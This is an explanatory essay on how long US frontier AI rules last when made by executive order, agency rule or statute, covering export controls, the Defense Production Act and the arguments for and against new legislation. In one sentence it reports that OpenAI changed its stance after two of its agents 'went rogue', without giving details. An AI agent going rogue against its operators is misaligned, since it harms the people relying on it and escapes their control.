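# How long frontier AI rules last: executive action compared with statute in the United States

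## What frontier AI rules rest on and what durability means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Lawmakers often define them by the computation used to train them. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In the United States, a legislature can impose duties on these developers, or on the companies that sell them chips, by passing a law, which creates a statutory regime. The president or a federal agency can also impose such duties under existing authority, meaning a power that an older statute or the Constitution already supplies.

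Executive action under existing authority is usually quicker than passing a statute, but it has a reputation for being easy to undo. People who want binding rules for frontier AI disagree about how bad that is. Some think a rule that the next president can cancel is hardly worth having, while others value being able to drop a bad rule quickly. Judging between these views requires knowing what each kind of rule rests on and what it means for a rule to last.

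### Making and unmaking a rule

A federal statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Repeal requires the same votes. No president can repeal or amend a statute alone, according to a passage from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research staff, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*. CRS added that how easily a policy below the level of statute can be reversed depends on the form it originally took.

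The most durable of those lesser forms is the agency rule. When Congress has delegated lawmaking power to an agency, the agency can issue rules that bind companies much as a statute does. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 ordinarily requires the agency to use a procedure called notice and comment. As *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) describes, the agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule, generally at least 30 days before it takes effect.

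To repeal a rule, an agency generally has to repeat the steps it took to adopt it, and courts review the repeal as closely as the adoption. The agency has to explain why it changed course, address any factual findings that supported the old rule, and consider people who had relied on it. It usually cannot avoid these requirements by postponing a rule it has already published, because courts treat a postponement as an amendment. A finished rule that has not yet been published in the Federal Register lacks this protection, and recent presidents have started their terms by telling agencies to withdraw such rules.

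An agency can skip the wait if it fits one of the Act's exceptions. The best known is "good cause", for cases where prior comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Others cover military and foreign affairs functions, and matters such as grants and contracts. Congress has also written exceptions into particular statutes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the chip controls rest on, exempts rules made under it from the ordinary notice-and-comment requirement.

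An agency that wants to act quickly usually issues an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency collects comments. Despite their name, many of these rules are not temporary. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a 2020 study that found agencies had never finalized about 60% of the interim final rules they had published since the early 1990s, and those rules stayed in force unchanged. Many of the important ones respond to emergencies. *Federal Rulemaking*, a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, covers 116 major interim final rules and 12 of a similar fast-track kind from January 2013 to January 2025, and 55 of those 128 concerned COVID-19.

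Courts may strike down rules that agencies issue in haste. In February 2026 the Justice Department issued an interim final rule on immigration appeals, relying partly on the foreign affairs exception. A federal district court found that the department's reading of the exception would have covered practically any immigration rule, and threw out the parts of the rule that fitted no exception. The government has appealed. Hart-Curran and Kranz treat the case as a sign that some courts will keep reading the exceptions narrowly, which matters for any frontier AI rule that an agency issues quickly under a statute without its own exemption.

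A president can issue or revoke an executive order, a written direction to the executive branch, with only a signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) illustrates this with an April 1992 order in which President George H. W. Bush made federal contractors tell their workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009.

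Guidance is weaker still, because it only explains how an agency interprets the law or plans to act. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, voted to seek comment on a policy statement about when federal rules override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt, or displace, state law. The last form is the voluntary agreement. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes one with AI companies, which the vice president presented as a way of working with the industry instead of regulating it.

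| Instrument | To make it | To undo it | Binds companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Both houses and the president, or a veto override | Another statute, or a ruling that it is unconstitutional | Yes |
| Notice-and-comment rule | Delegated power, proposal, comments, reasons | The same procedure again, or an act of Congress | Yes |
| Interim final rule | Delegated power and a lawful exception | A new rule, which may also use an exception | Yes, usually at once |
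| Executive order | President's signature | A later president's signature | Only through a power from Congress or the Constitution |
| Guidance | Agency publication | Agency withdrawal | No |
| Voluntary agreement | Consent of both sides | Either side walks away | No |

The ranking is approximate in the middle. An interim final rule is formally as hard to repeal as any other binding rule, but the grounds that let one administration skip prior comment will often let the next one skip it too, and a court may strike the rule down because it was issued without prior comment.

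### The rule and the power behind it

A rule made under existing authority also rests on a statute, but an older and more general one. An agency that rescinds such a rule keeps its authority, so a later official can issue a new version without going back to Congress. Repealing a statute is more final because it also removes the authority to act.

Chip exports show how much policy can change under the same law. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole through which Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in overseas data centers. Congress passed no new law in between. The same export control powers allowed both the loosening and the tightening.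 They had earlier supported the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide scheme for licensing advanced chips, which the Trump administration dropped.

Whether this is reassuring depends on who is president. A president can use the power to restore strict rules, or leave it unused for a whole term without a vote in Congress.

The statutory power behind a rule can also end. Congress can repeal it or let it expire. The main powers of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilization, lapse unless Congress renews them. A court can decide that the statute never gave the agency as much power as the agency thought. And if Congress cancels a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law with a fast-track procedure for overturning recent rules, the agency cannot reissue it in substantially the same form without new legislation.

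Congress can also move a policy up the table by codifying it, which means writing into statute what the executive has already done. Congress did this with sanctions on Russia that began as executive orders, and a president who wants to lift them must now follow the procedure in the statute.

### How an order reaches a company

A president needs legal authority to order an AI developer to do something. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal effect only if its authority comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that most orders govern officials and affect private parties indirectly. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither source gave him that power. Courts still use the framework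 from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is strongest with authorization from Congress, less secure where Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will.

Executive orders that rest on the Constitution alone mostly concern foreign relations and the military. An order meant to bind a private developer in the United States therefore needs authority from a statute, and two statutes come up repeatedly in AI policy.

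The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defense and require companies to put national defense contracts first. It can also cover civilian goods. In April 2020 President Trump found that meat and poultry met its criteria and gave the agriculture secretary authority over them under the Act, to keep processing plants running through the pandemic. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, used the Act to require reports from developers of the largest models.

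The other is the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sensitive exports. Export controls on chips are familiar, but in June 2026 the government applied them to AI models. Officials worried that users could bypass the safeguards on two new models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended access for everyone. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that more than 100 approved American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and that the government lifted its restrictions four days later, though non-American organizations still faced limits on that model. The government needed no new law to impose the restrictions, and it lifted most of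 them in under three weeks.

Without such a power, a president has to work through what agencies can already do. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which the government may examine the most capable models for 30 days before release. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, could not cancel state AI laws, so it directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money.

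In a smaller example, Trump has ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, and in November 2026 he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, would make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding requirement would probably take a formal rulemaking, with an analysis of costs and benefits, and might conflict with the First Amendment. The SEC could issue guidance more easily, but companies would have no legal duty to follow it.

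### Three tests of durability

The table measures legal effort, which is only part of what people mean when they say that a rule lasts. A rule can last in at least three senses, and it can last in one but not another.

The narrowest test is whether the text stays on the books. A rule fails this test when someone revokes, rescinds or repeals it, when it expires, or when a court strikes it down. The test is easy to apply because the answer is on the public record, and much of the argument about executive orders implicitly relies on it. But a text can stay on the books and achieve little. In his first week in office, President Obama issued an order that his administration presented as the first step towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility. According to the Congressional Research Service, the facility was still open in July 2024.

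Durability also depends on enforcement. Officials may decline to apply a rule that remains legally in force, and outsiders can find it hard to tell this from ordinary caution or delay. Lau and colleagues relay a New York Times account of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Commerce agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its list of restricted foreign companies only on 23 November 2026, after weeks of scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. The general ban on smuggling chips was in force throughout, so counting the rules in force would not have revealed any lapse in enforcement.

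The third test is whether companies behave differently because of the rule. It matters most for safety but is the hardest to apply, because it requires guessing what a company would have done without the rule. Companies can do more than a rule requires, as when Anthropic shut out its American users to comply with a directive about foreigners. Their behavior can also lag behind a rule. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped as of that month, and Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments to China.

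A rule's effects on behavior can also outlive it. Hart-Curran and Kranz point out that a hasty deregulatory rule extending a compliance deadline helps the regulated industry for as long as it stands, even if a court later finds it unlawful. A short-lived strict rule should also have lasting effects if companies keep something they built because of it, such as a testing team or a reporting system. Slaughter and May's guidance on Executive Order 14409 suggests one reason they might, which is that voluntary standards may later become obligations and early participants may get to influence them.

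### The position in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI, and states including California, New York and Colorado are regulating AI in its absence (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Federal policy consists of four executive measures: the voluntary framework of Executive Order 14409, the industry accord, the campaign against state laws under Executive Order 14365, and export controls on chips. Only the export controls directly bind the companies that build or supply frontier AI. After November's midterm elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027, while Trump will remain president until January 2029. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, Crowell & Moring (2026)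 finds bipartisan interest in several kinds of AI bill but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Chip restrictions may come sooner, since House leaders of both parties support adding them to the annual defense bill before the current Congress ends. Any other frontier AI statute will need either Trump's signature or the votes of about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to reach the two-thirds required to override his veto.

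## The case for legislating because executive rules do not last

Many people want a frontier AI statute despite the risk of a veto, partly because a later president can undo whatever this one orders. The strongest version of their argument is that companies are unlikely to build expensive safety systems to satisfy a rule they expect to disappear, so a temporary rule achieves less than a lasting one even while it is in force. Supporters often add that Congress has the better claim to decide such large questions and that only Congress can supply new penalties and money.

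### Who holds this view

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal AI law in June 2026, days after Trump signed the order creating a voluntary testing framework. They wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that the law must survive "changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities", and that only a law written by both parties would last. Their draft would make large developers publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and undergo independent audits.

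Obernolte and Trahan also wrote the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that by November Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. By the pair's own standard, a one-party version would be less likely to last.

In the Brookings Institution commentary *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) ask Congress to end "volatile, ad hoc, executive-led decisionmaking". Their example is the June export directive to Anthropic. They worry about rules that appear suddenly as well as rules that disappear, and think developers will face constant instability as long as the executive can issue such directives at will.

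OpenAI recently joined this camp. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports that the company changed its position in July, after two of its agents went rogue. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national regulation and a "durable federal framework", with common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting for the few companies at the frontier. Some observers doubt that safety is the company's only motive, including an expert Fortune (2026) quoted in August, after OpenAI asked California to add rules to its AI safety law.

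In November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, released a roadmap that, according to Lau and colleagues, calls for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules, and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The group wrote in its *Insights & Statements*, about a 6-3 court ruling that did not concern AI, that "lasting stability depends on Congress reclaiming its role".

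Others mainly object to relying on voluntary promises. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US law and policy at LawAI, a legal research institute, says that voluntary reports from AI companies have proved insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the White House's voluntary accord but argued that a single company backing out of its commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). When he published his proposals for legislation on 30 November, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants to ban superintelligent AI, replied: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) has the exchange.)

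These last statements are good reasons for binding rules, but a binding regulation under existing authority might also meet the need. They are reasons for a statute only if existing powers don't cover the conduct in question, or if a rule made under those powers would not last.

People can also want a durable law without wanting a strict one. The Trump administration has asked for legislation, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), mainly to replace conflicting state laws with a uniform policy. A statute would make that policy last as well.

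### Why a temporary duty gets thin compliance

Safety work takes time to build up. A developer needs secure test systems, earlier results to compare against, and people who can test a model for dangerous abilities. Independent audits also need auditors, and few people will start an audit firm if a president could end demand for its work by revoking an order. States are still deciding who the auditors will be. Beier and MacCarthy credit Illinois with the first requirement for annual third-party audits of large models. Two California bills that Lehane endorsed in September would create a process for designating qualified assessors and a registration system for AI auditors.

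Some of this work can go faster, especially at AI developers. Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical employees onto alignment, security and monitoring work and plans to add more than 100 others, InfoCom reports. The Commerce Department was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic by June 2026 without a frontier AI statute, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Independent auditing is harder to speed up, because a state would have to create a new profession, while a large company can reassign its own staff.

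How much a company invests also depends on how long it expects the duty to last. Economists call this a problem of credible commitment. A government may want companies to plan for the next decade, but they will do so only if they believe it will not, or cannot, change the rule. The government can make its commitment credible by making the rule hard to repeal.

Suppose an executive order requires a developer to test and document every new model. The company can build its own team for $40 million and run it for $10 million a year, or it can pay contractors $20 million a year for reports that technically comply with the order but from which the company learns very little. A new president takes office in two years and may revoke the order. Otherwise, it will last ten years in total. The figures are invented and ignore interest.

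| Company's choice | Total cost if the order lasts 2 years | Total cost if it lasts 10 years | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the team now | $60 million | $140 million | $100 million |
| Hire contractors, then build the team only if the order survives | $40 million | $160 million | $100 million |
| Hire contractors throughout | $40 million | $200 million | $120 million |

At even odds of revocation, the company gains nothing by building the team now. If revocation is any likelier than that, waiting is cheaper, and the company spends two years buying reports. It complies with the order throughout, but the public gets little of the safety work the order was meant to produce.

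If the company had to choose permanently between a team and contractors, it would build the team unless the chance of revocation was above 75%. Because it can wait, it holds off at anything above 50%. If a duty had only a 10% chance of repeal after two years, the company would build the team now, since that would cost $132 million on average and waiting would cost $148 million. If a statute lowers the odds of repeal that far, companies have a reason to invest from the start.

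The example assumes that the team is worthless once the order is gone, which may be the weakest part of the argument. If the company would have spent half the set-up money anyway, the order adds only $20 million to its set-up costs, and building now is never more expensive than waiting. Companies have other reasons to spend. Beier and MacCarthy say that business customers want to hold AI providers liable for security failures that harm them. Harvard's *AI Governance at a Crossroads* (2025) predicted that without federal mandates, more of the work of managing AI risk would fall to private companies.

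The example also assumes that the regulator accepts the contractors' reports. A regulator with enough expert inspectors could reject them, and the company would then have to build the team regardless of how long it expected the order to last.

A statute has this advantage only if companies expect it to stay in force unchanged. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a lighter law before any court had ruled on it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that the EU had just agreed to cut back rules much like those OpenAI wants. Lehane also wants regulation that can evolve with the technology. Congress could allow for that by writing the basic duty into law and leaving the technical thresholds to an agency, but a later administration could then change the thresholds by ordinary rulemaking, so auditors would know that audits would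 continue but not what they would cover.

### What evidence would count against it

If the argument is right, companies should spend more on compliance when they expect a duty to last. Biden's 2023 order offers a partial test. Trump had campaigned on revoking it, so after the November 2024 election developers had good reason to expect its revocation. If they kept hiring testers at the same rate that winter, and kept them after the revocation in January 2025, then the order's expected life probably mattered less than the argument assumes. But state laws, customers and the companies' own worries could also explain why the testers stayed. It would be better evidence against the argument if companies complied just as little with a statute that was unlikely to be repealed, since that would suggest weak enforcement was the cause.

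Some events of 2026 suggest that companies will invest in compliance without a lasting legal duty. In November, Nvidia announced new export compliance measures, including a requirement that some overseas cloud providers verify the location of its chips, even though the export rules could easily change again. But its chief executive was preparing to testify before Congress during a scandal, so political pressure probably explains the timing better than the rules do.

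Anthropic has taken steps that no federal law requires. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, given outside evaluators inside access, and plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on later ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Competition probably explains the difference. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

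A rule that bound every American developer would remove much of that competitive disadvantage, and could do so even if it lasted only three years. Anthropic's behavior is therefore better evidence for making rules binding than for making them last.

### Why Congress should decide

The legitimacy argument is that elected legislators should settle large questions about how a society handles a powerful technology, in public and with the opposition present. It does not depend on how companies respond. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told NPR that the public wants AI safeguards and that it is Congress's job to act (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Lehane makes a similar argument about frontier laboratories, which largely set their own safety rules. He wants democratically accountable standards to replace that private system.

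The same principle limits presidents who want fewer rules. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Supreme Court precedent also gives the argument some support. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance. A general AI model licensing scheme based on the Defense Production Act would invite a challenge on that ground.

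Defenders of existing authority can reply that Congress has already legislated, for instance by giving the Commerce Department broad discretion in the Export Control Reform Act. The proposed statutes would also delegate the hardest decisions. Crowell & Moring report that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Congress would give the secretary this power and set the test for using it, but the secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would decide whether to stop a model.

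Beier and MacCarthy expect that if the executive keeps its current export powers, it will ignore any new framework and pursue its own short-term aims. They want Congress to hold export directives to the same standards as the rest of the law. On this view, a good statute must limit the powers presidents already use and also create new duties for companies.

Evidence about compliance spending cannot refute an argument about who should decide. A critic could instead point to Congress's record. If Congress goes several more years without passing a law, leaving the decision to Congress will mean leaving it to the companies, which Lehane objects to.

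### Penalties, staff and money

Congress can create crimes, set new fines and appropriate money, none of which an executive order can do. Beier and MacCarthy want serious civil and criminal penalties for material violations. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would let state attorneys general receive companies' reports and take enforcement action. That provision could help the rules last, because a president who disliked the law could tell federal officials to ignore it, but not state attorneys general.

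Existing statutes carry penalties, and those for breaking export controls include prison. But an agency that relies on an older law can punish only what that law makes an offense. Export law lets the government punish a company for sending a controlled item abroad without a license, but not for failing to test its model.

A similar argument applies to funding. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI Action Plan needs support from Congress* calls executive plans and orders "short term plays without appropriations". In February 2025, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told Axios (2025) that if Congress funded the AI Safety Institute (the Commerce Department's model-testing body) and told the executive to run it, the executive "has to execute it".

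Lieu may have been too confident, because Congress usually has to renew an agency's funding every year, and the money can run out while the duty remains. The executive can also withhold funds. The Leadership Now Project, for example, has called on the Trump administration to restore federal funding for a rail tunnel under the Hudson River.

Congress could fund more testing through a spending bill without regulating anyone. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lobbied Congress for a bigger testing budget and more scientists at the Commerce Department, while opposing any requirement that the government approve models before release. The most direct way to test whether a statute protects an office better than an annual budget does would be to compare offices that Congress had written into law with offices that existed only by executive decision, looking at their staff and spending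 before and after a change of president.

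## The case for existing authority: speed and the chance to correct mistakes

Congress may not pass a frontier AI law for years, and until it does, the federal government can impose binding duties on developers only under existing authority. Some people who support using that authority would prefer a statute but think a rule that lasts three years is better than no rule. Others think it is an advantage that a rule is easy to remove, because early rules for a fast-changing technology will often be wrong. People who hold this second view may not welcome a statute even once Congress can pass one.

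### What the government can already do

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (July 2024) concludes that the government would need new legislation to track and license advanced chips, the training of frontier models and their release, but that older laws could support parts of such a system. It considers five sources of power particularly promising: the Defense Production Act, export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (which lets the president restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency), conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers.

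Officials can use some of these powers almost at once. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". By the end of January 2024, about three months after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department said it was requiring developers to report safety test results. Export controls also apply inside the United States, because showing a controlled item to a foreign national there counts as an export. This is probably how officials could use them in June 2026 to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models. But the controls generally don't cover published software, so they do little to prevent the release of an open model.

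The institute also noted that an indefinite reporting duty was unusual, because Commerce had mostly used Section 705 for one-off surveys of defense industries and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Some Republican officials and industry groups questioned whether the duty was legal. The institute found their arguments weak, though it had its own worries about executive overreach. The Act was also due to expire in September 2025.

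Other groups gave similar advice. *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress and its partner Governing for Impact, urged agencies to use every tool they had. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that relying on existing powers was the most effective approach, "at least in the near term", and identified areas where agencies might need new law.

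### A few years of rules instead of none

The Institute for Law & AI warned in 2024 that major federal AI legislation could be years away, and Congress has still not passed a comprehensive law. The new Congress may do better, but some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

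Winter and Bullock (2026), both at the Institute for Law & AI, argue in *Radical Optionality* that delay matters because a government needs years to hire experts, set up secure testing and learn to handle companies' secrets. They say it can't wait until a danger is obvious to start. They want it to avoid heavy regulation for now while it builds the ability to regulate later.

Regulators can start with reporting duties, which place little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule Commerce proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to each email the department once every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often. Commerce abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

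Reporting also avoids much of the problem of thin compliance. A company may not build a testing team for a rule it expects to disappear, but it can send in results it already has. If the rule is revoked, the government keeps what its officials learned from those results for as long as they stay. A reporting rule does little about a company that tests badly, because a report is only as good as the testing behind it.

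A temporary rule may also change habits in ways that outlast it. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, propose temporary law as a kind of nudge, with smoking bans as their main example. A bar that goes smoke-free under a temporary ban may stay that way after the ban ends if its customers prefer it. AI developers' customers might similarly come to expect safety reports, though nobody has shown that they would.

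However, executive action is not always quick, and quick action can be unclear. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a stalled draft order, circulated inside the administration, that called for a self-regulatory organization for frontier developers. The administration did adopt the voluntary testing framework, but had still not published it in October 2026. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, or whether companies could still share their models with foreign governments.

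### Thresholds that go out of date

Computation thresholds best illustrate the argument that reversibility is a benefit. Lawmakers use training computation as a stand-in for what a model can do because it is easy to measure, but the connection weakens as training methods improve. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years and about 10^24 in four. A statute fixed at 10^26 would then miss models with the abilities it was meant to cover. Cheaper chips would also let more developers cross the threshold, so the statute would start to apply to models that were no longer among the most capable.

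Thresholds based on cost have the same problem. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. The final training run of the model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research. Winter and Bullock think a cost that low would have made the bill's cutoff more or less obsolete within months. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the number, while an agency could have updated it much faster. Under its export control powers, Commerce can change a threshold without asking for comments first.

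Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had a definition that a regulator could update more easily, but Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed cost cutoff to reassure startups that the bill would never apply to them. An agency that can raise a threshold quickly can also lower it quickly, so small companies may prefer a predictable threshold even if it becomes outdated.

An agency may also struggle to keep a threshold current even when it has the power to change it. For this reason, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead of the models themselves. The United States already regulates banking and insurance this way. The European Union's AI Act also limits what its regulator can update. The regulator can change the threshold and has a lot of discretion over which models count as posing systemic risk,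 but it can't change the legislators' decision to regulate models. Companies often can't tell whether a modified model counts as a new one under the Act.

The staleness argument supports agency discretion, which a new law can also provide by leaving the thresholds to an agency. Winter and Bullock favor laws written that way, and they also support new legislation to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Staleness is a reason to prefer existing authority only when the alternative is a statute that fixes the thresholds.

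A statute could also make mistakes harder to correct by limiting what states can do. According to Broadband Breakfast, the original version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties for AI developers to report incidents, undergo outside audits or disclose risks. If Congress set those duties too low, states could not add stronger ones. Trahan's November version would let more protective state laws stand, so states could still correct the mistake.

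### Temporary laws as experiments

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), which predates frontier AI, examines statutes with sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. Gersen mainly argues that a legislature that decides in two stages should make fewer lasting mistakes, because it knows at least as much at the second stage as at the first. This benefit grows with the legislature's initial uncertainty. He thinks temporary law suits newly recognized risks especially well, since the public often overreacts to them and politicians feel that they have to act. A temporary law lets Congress respond without committing itself permanently.

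The idea is old. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding partly because it would make Congress publicly debate the army at least that often.

In *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* (2015), Ranchordás similarly suggests that regulators who cannot predict how a new technology will develop try rules on a small scale, for a limited time, and evaluate them at the end. Several American regulators had already adopted temporary rules for the ride services Uber and Lyft. In other cases she prefers a "sunrise" clause, which brings a rule into force only after a set date and once certain conditions hold. For frontier AI, such a clause could make a duty start when a model first shows a particular dangerous ability.

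These proposals depend on someone looking at the evidence when the time comes, and the record is mixed. Gersen describes a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers that Congress extended and then made permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress also let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal as depending on the underlying permanent policy and whether key legislators accept it, rather than on the temporary policy itself. According to *Experimental Rules* (2014), agencies rarely adopt rules designed to expire and produce data, either because interest groups get less out of short-lived rules or because such rules cost more to adopt.

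Gersen also points out that companies may underreact to a costly rule they expect to lapse. Lawmakers could then conclude that the rule does not work and drop it, even though a permanent version would have worked. A short trial of mandatory audits could easily fail in this way. He expects lawmakers to learn more from temporary law when it leaves private incentives alone and gives outside research time to develop. Simple reporting comes closer to meeting those conditions than auditing does.

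A law with a sunset clause lapses on a set date unless Congress renews it, and Gersen argues that this strengthens Congress relative to the executive branch. By contrast, a president decides when to revoke an executive order and need not review how it has worked.

### Reversal as a check on regulators

Reversibility also appeals to people who want little regulation. The International Center for Law & Economics, which favors light regulation, recommends waivers, pilot programs and time-limited experimental authorities that would let companies deploy AI while agencies gather evidence. People who thought the AI Diffusion Rule was a mistake can point out that the Trump administration dropped it without a vote in Congress. Winter and Bullock, who expect some regulation to be necessary, cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of Congress misjudging a technology. Congress wrote the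 law to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

The same people often want a statute where it would protect companies. The center asks Congress to override conflicting state laws on how companies design, develop and train models. The Trump administration has similarly asked Congress to displace state AI laws, although the National Law Review (2026) describes its continued preference for executive action and administrative flexibility over new legislation. A reasonable argument for overriding state laws is that a company can adapt to one changing federal rule more easily than to fifty state ones. But this combination would make companies' protection from state laws durable while leaving their federal duties easy to remove.

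Easy reversal is also a better check on a previous president's decisions than on the current president's. The export powers that let the government lift its restrictions on Anthropic within weeks had also let it impose them without warning.

### Elections and evidence

One objection is that a new president removes good and bad rules alike. If reversals follow elections instead of evidence, easy reversal does not correct mistakes. This objection matters more when the original rule was more likely to be right.

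Suppose a good rule produces 10 units of benefit a year for ten years and a bad rule does 10 units of harm a year. Nobody can tell whether a rule is good or bad until two years have passed, when it either ends or continues for the other eight. The table gives the expected benefit over the ten years, using these invented numbers.

| What happens after two years | Rule equally likely to be good or bad | Rule 80% likely to be good |
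|---|---|---|
| The rule always stays | 0 | 60 |
| Half of all rules end, good and bad alike | 0 | 36 |
| Officials end only the bad rules | 40 | 76 |
| 60% of good rules and 40% of bad ones survive | 8 | 44 |
| 95% of good rules and 90% of bad ones survive | 2 | 58 |

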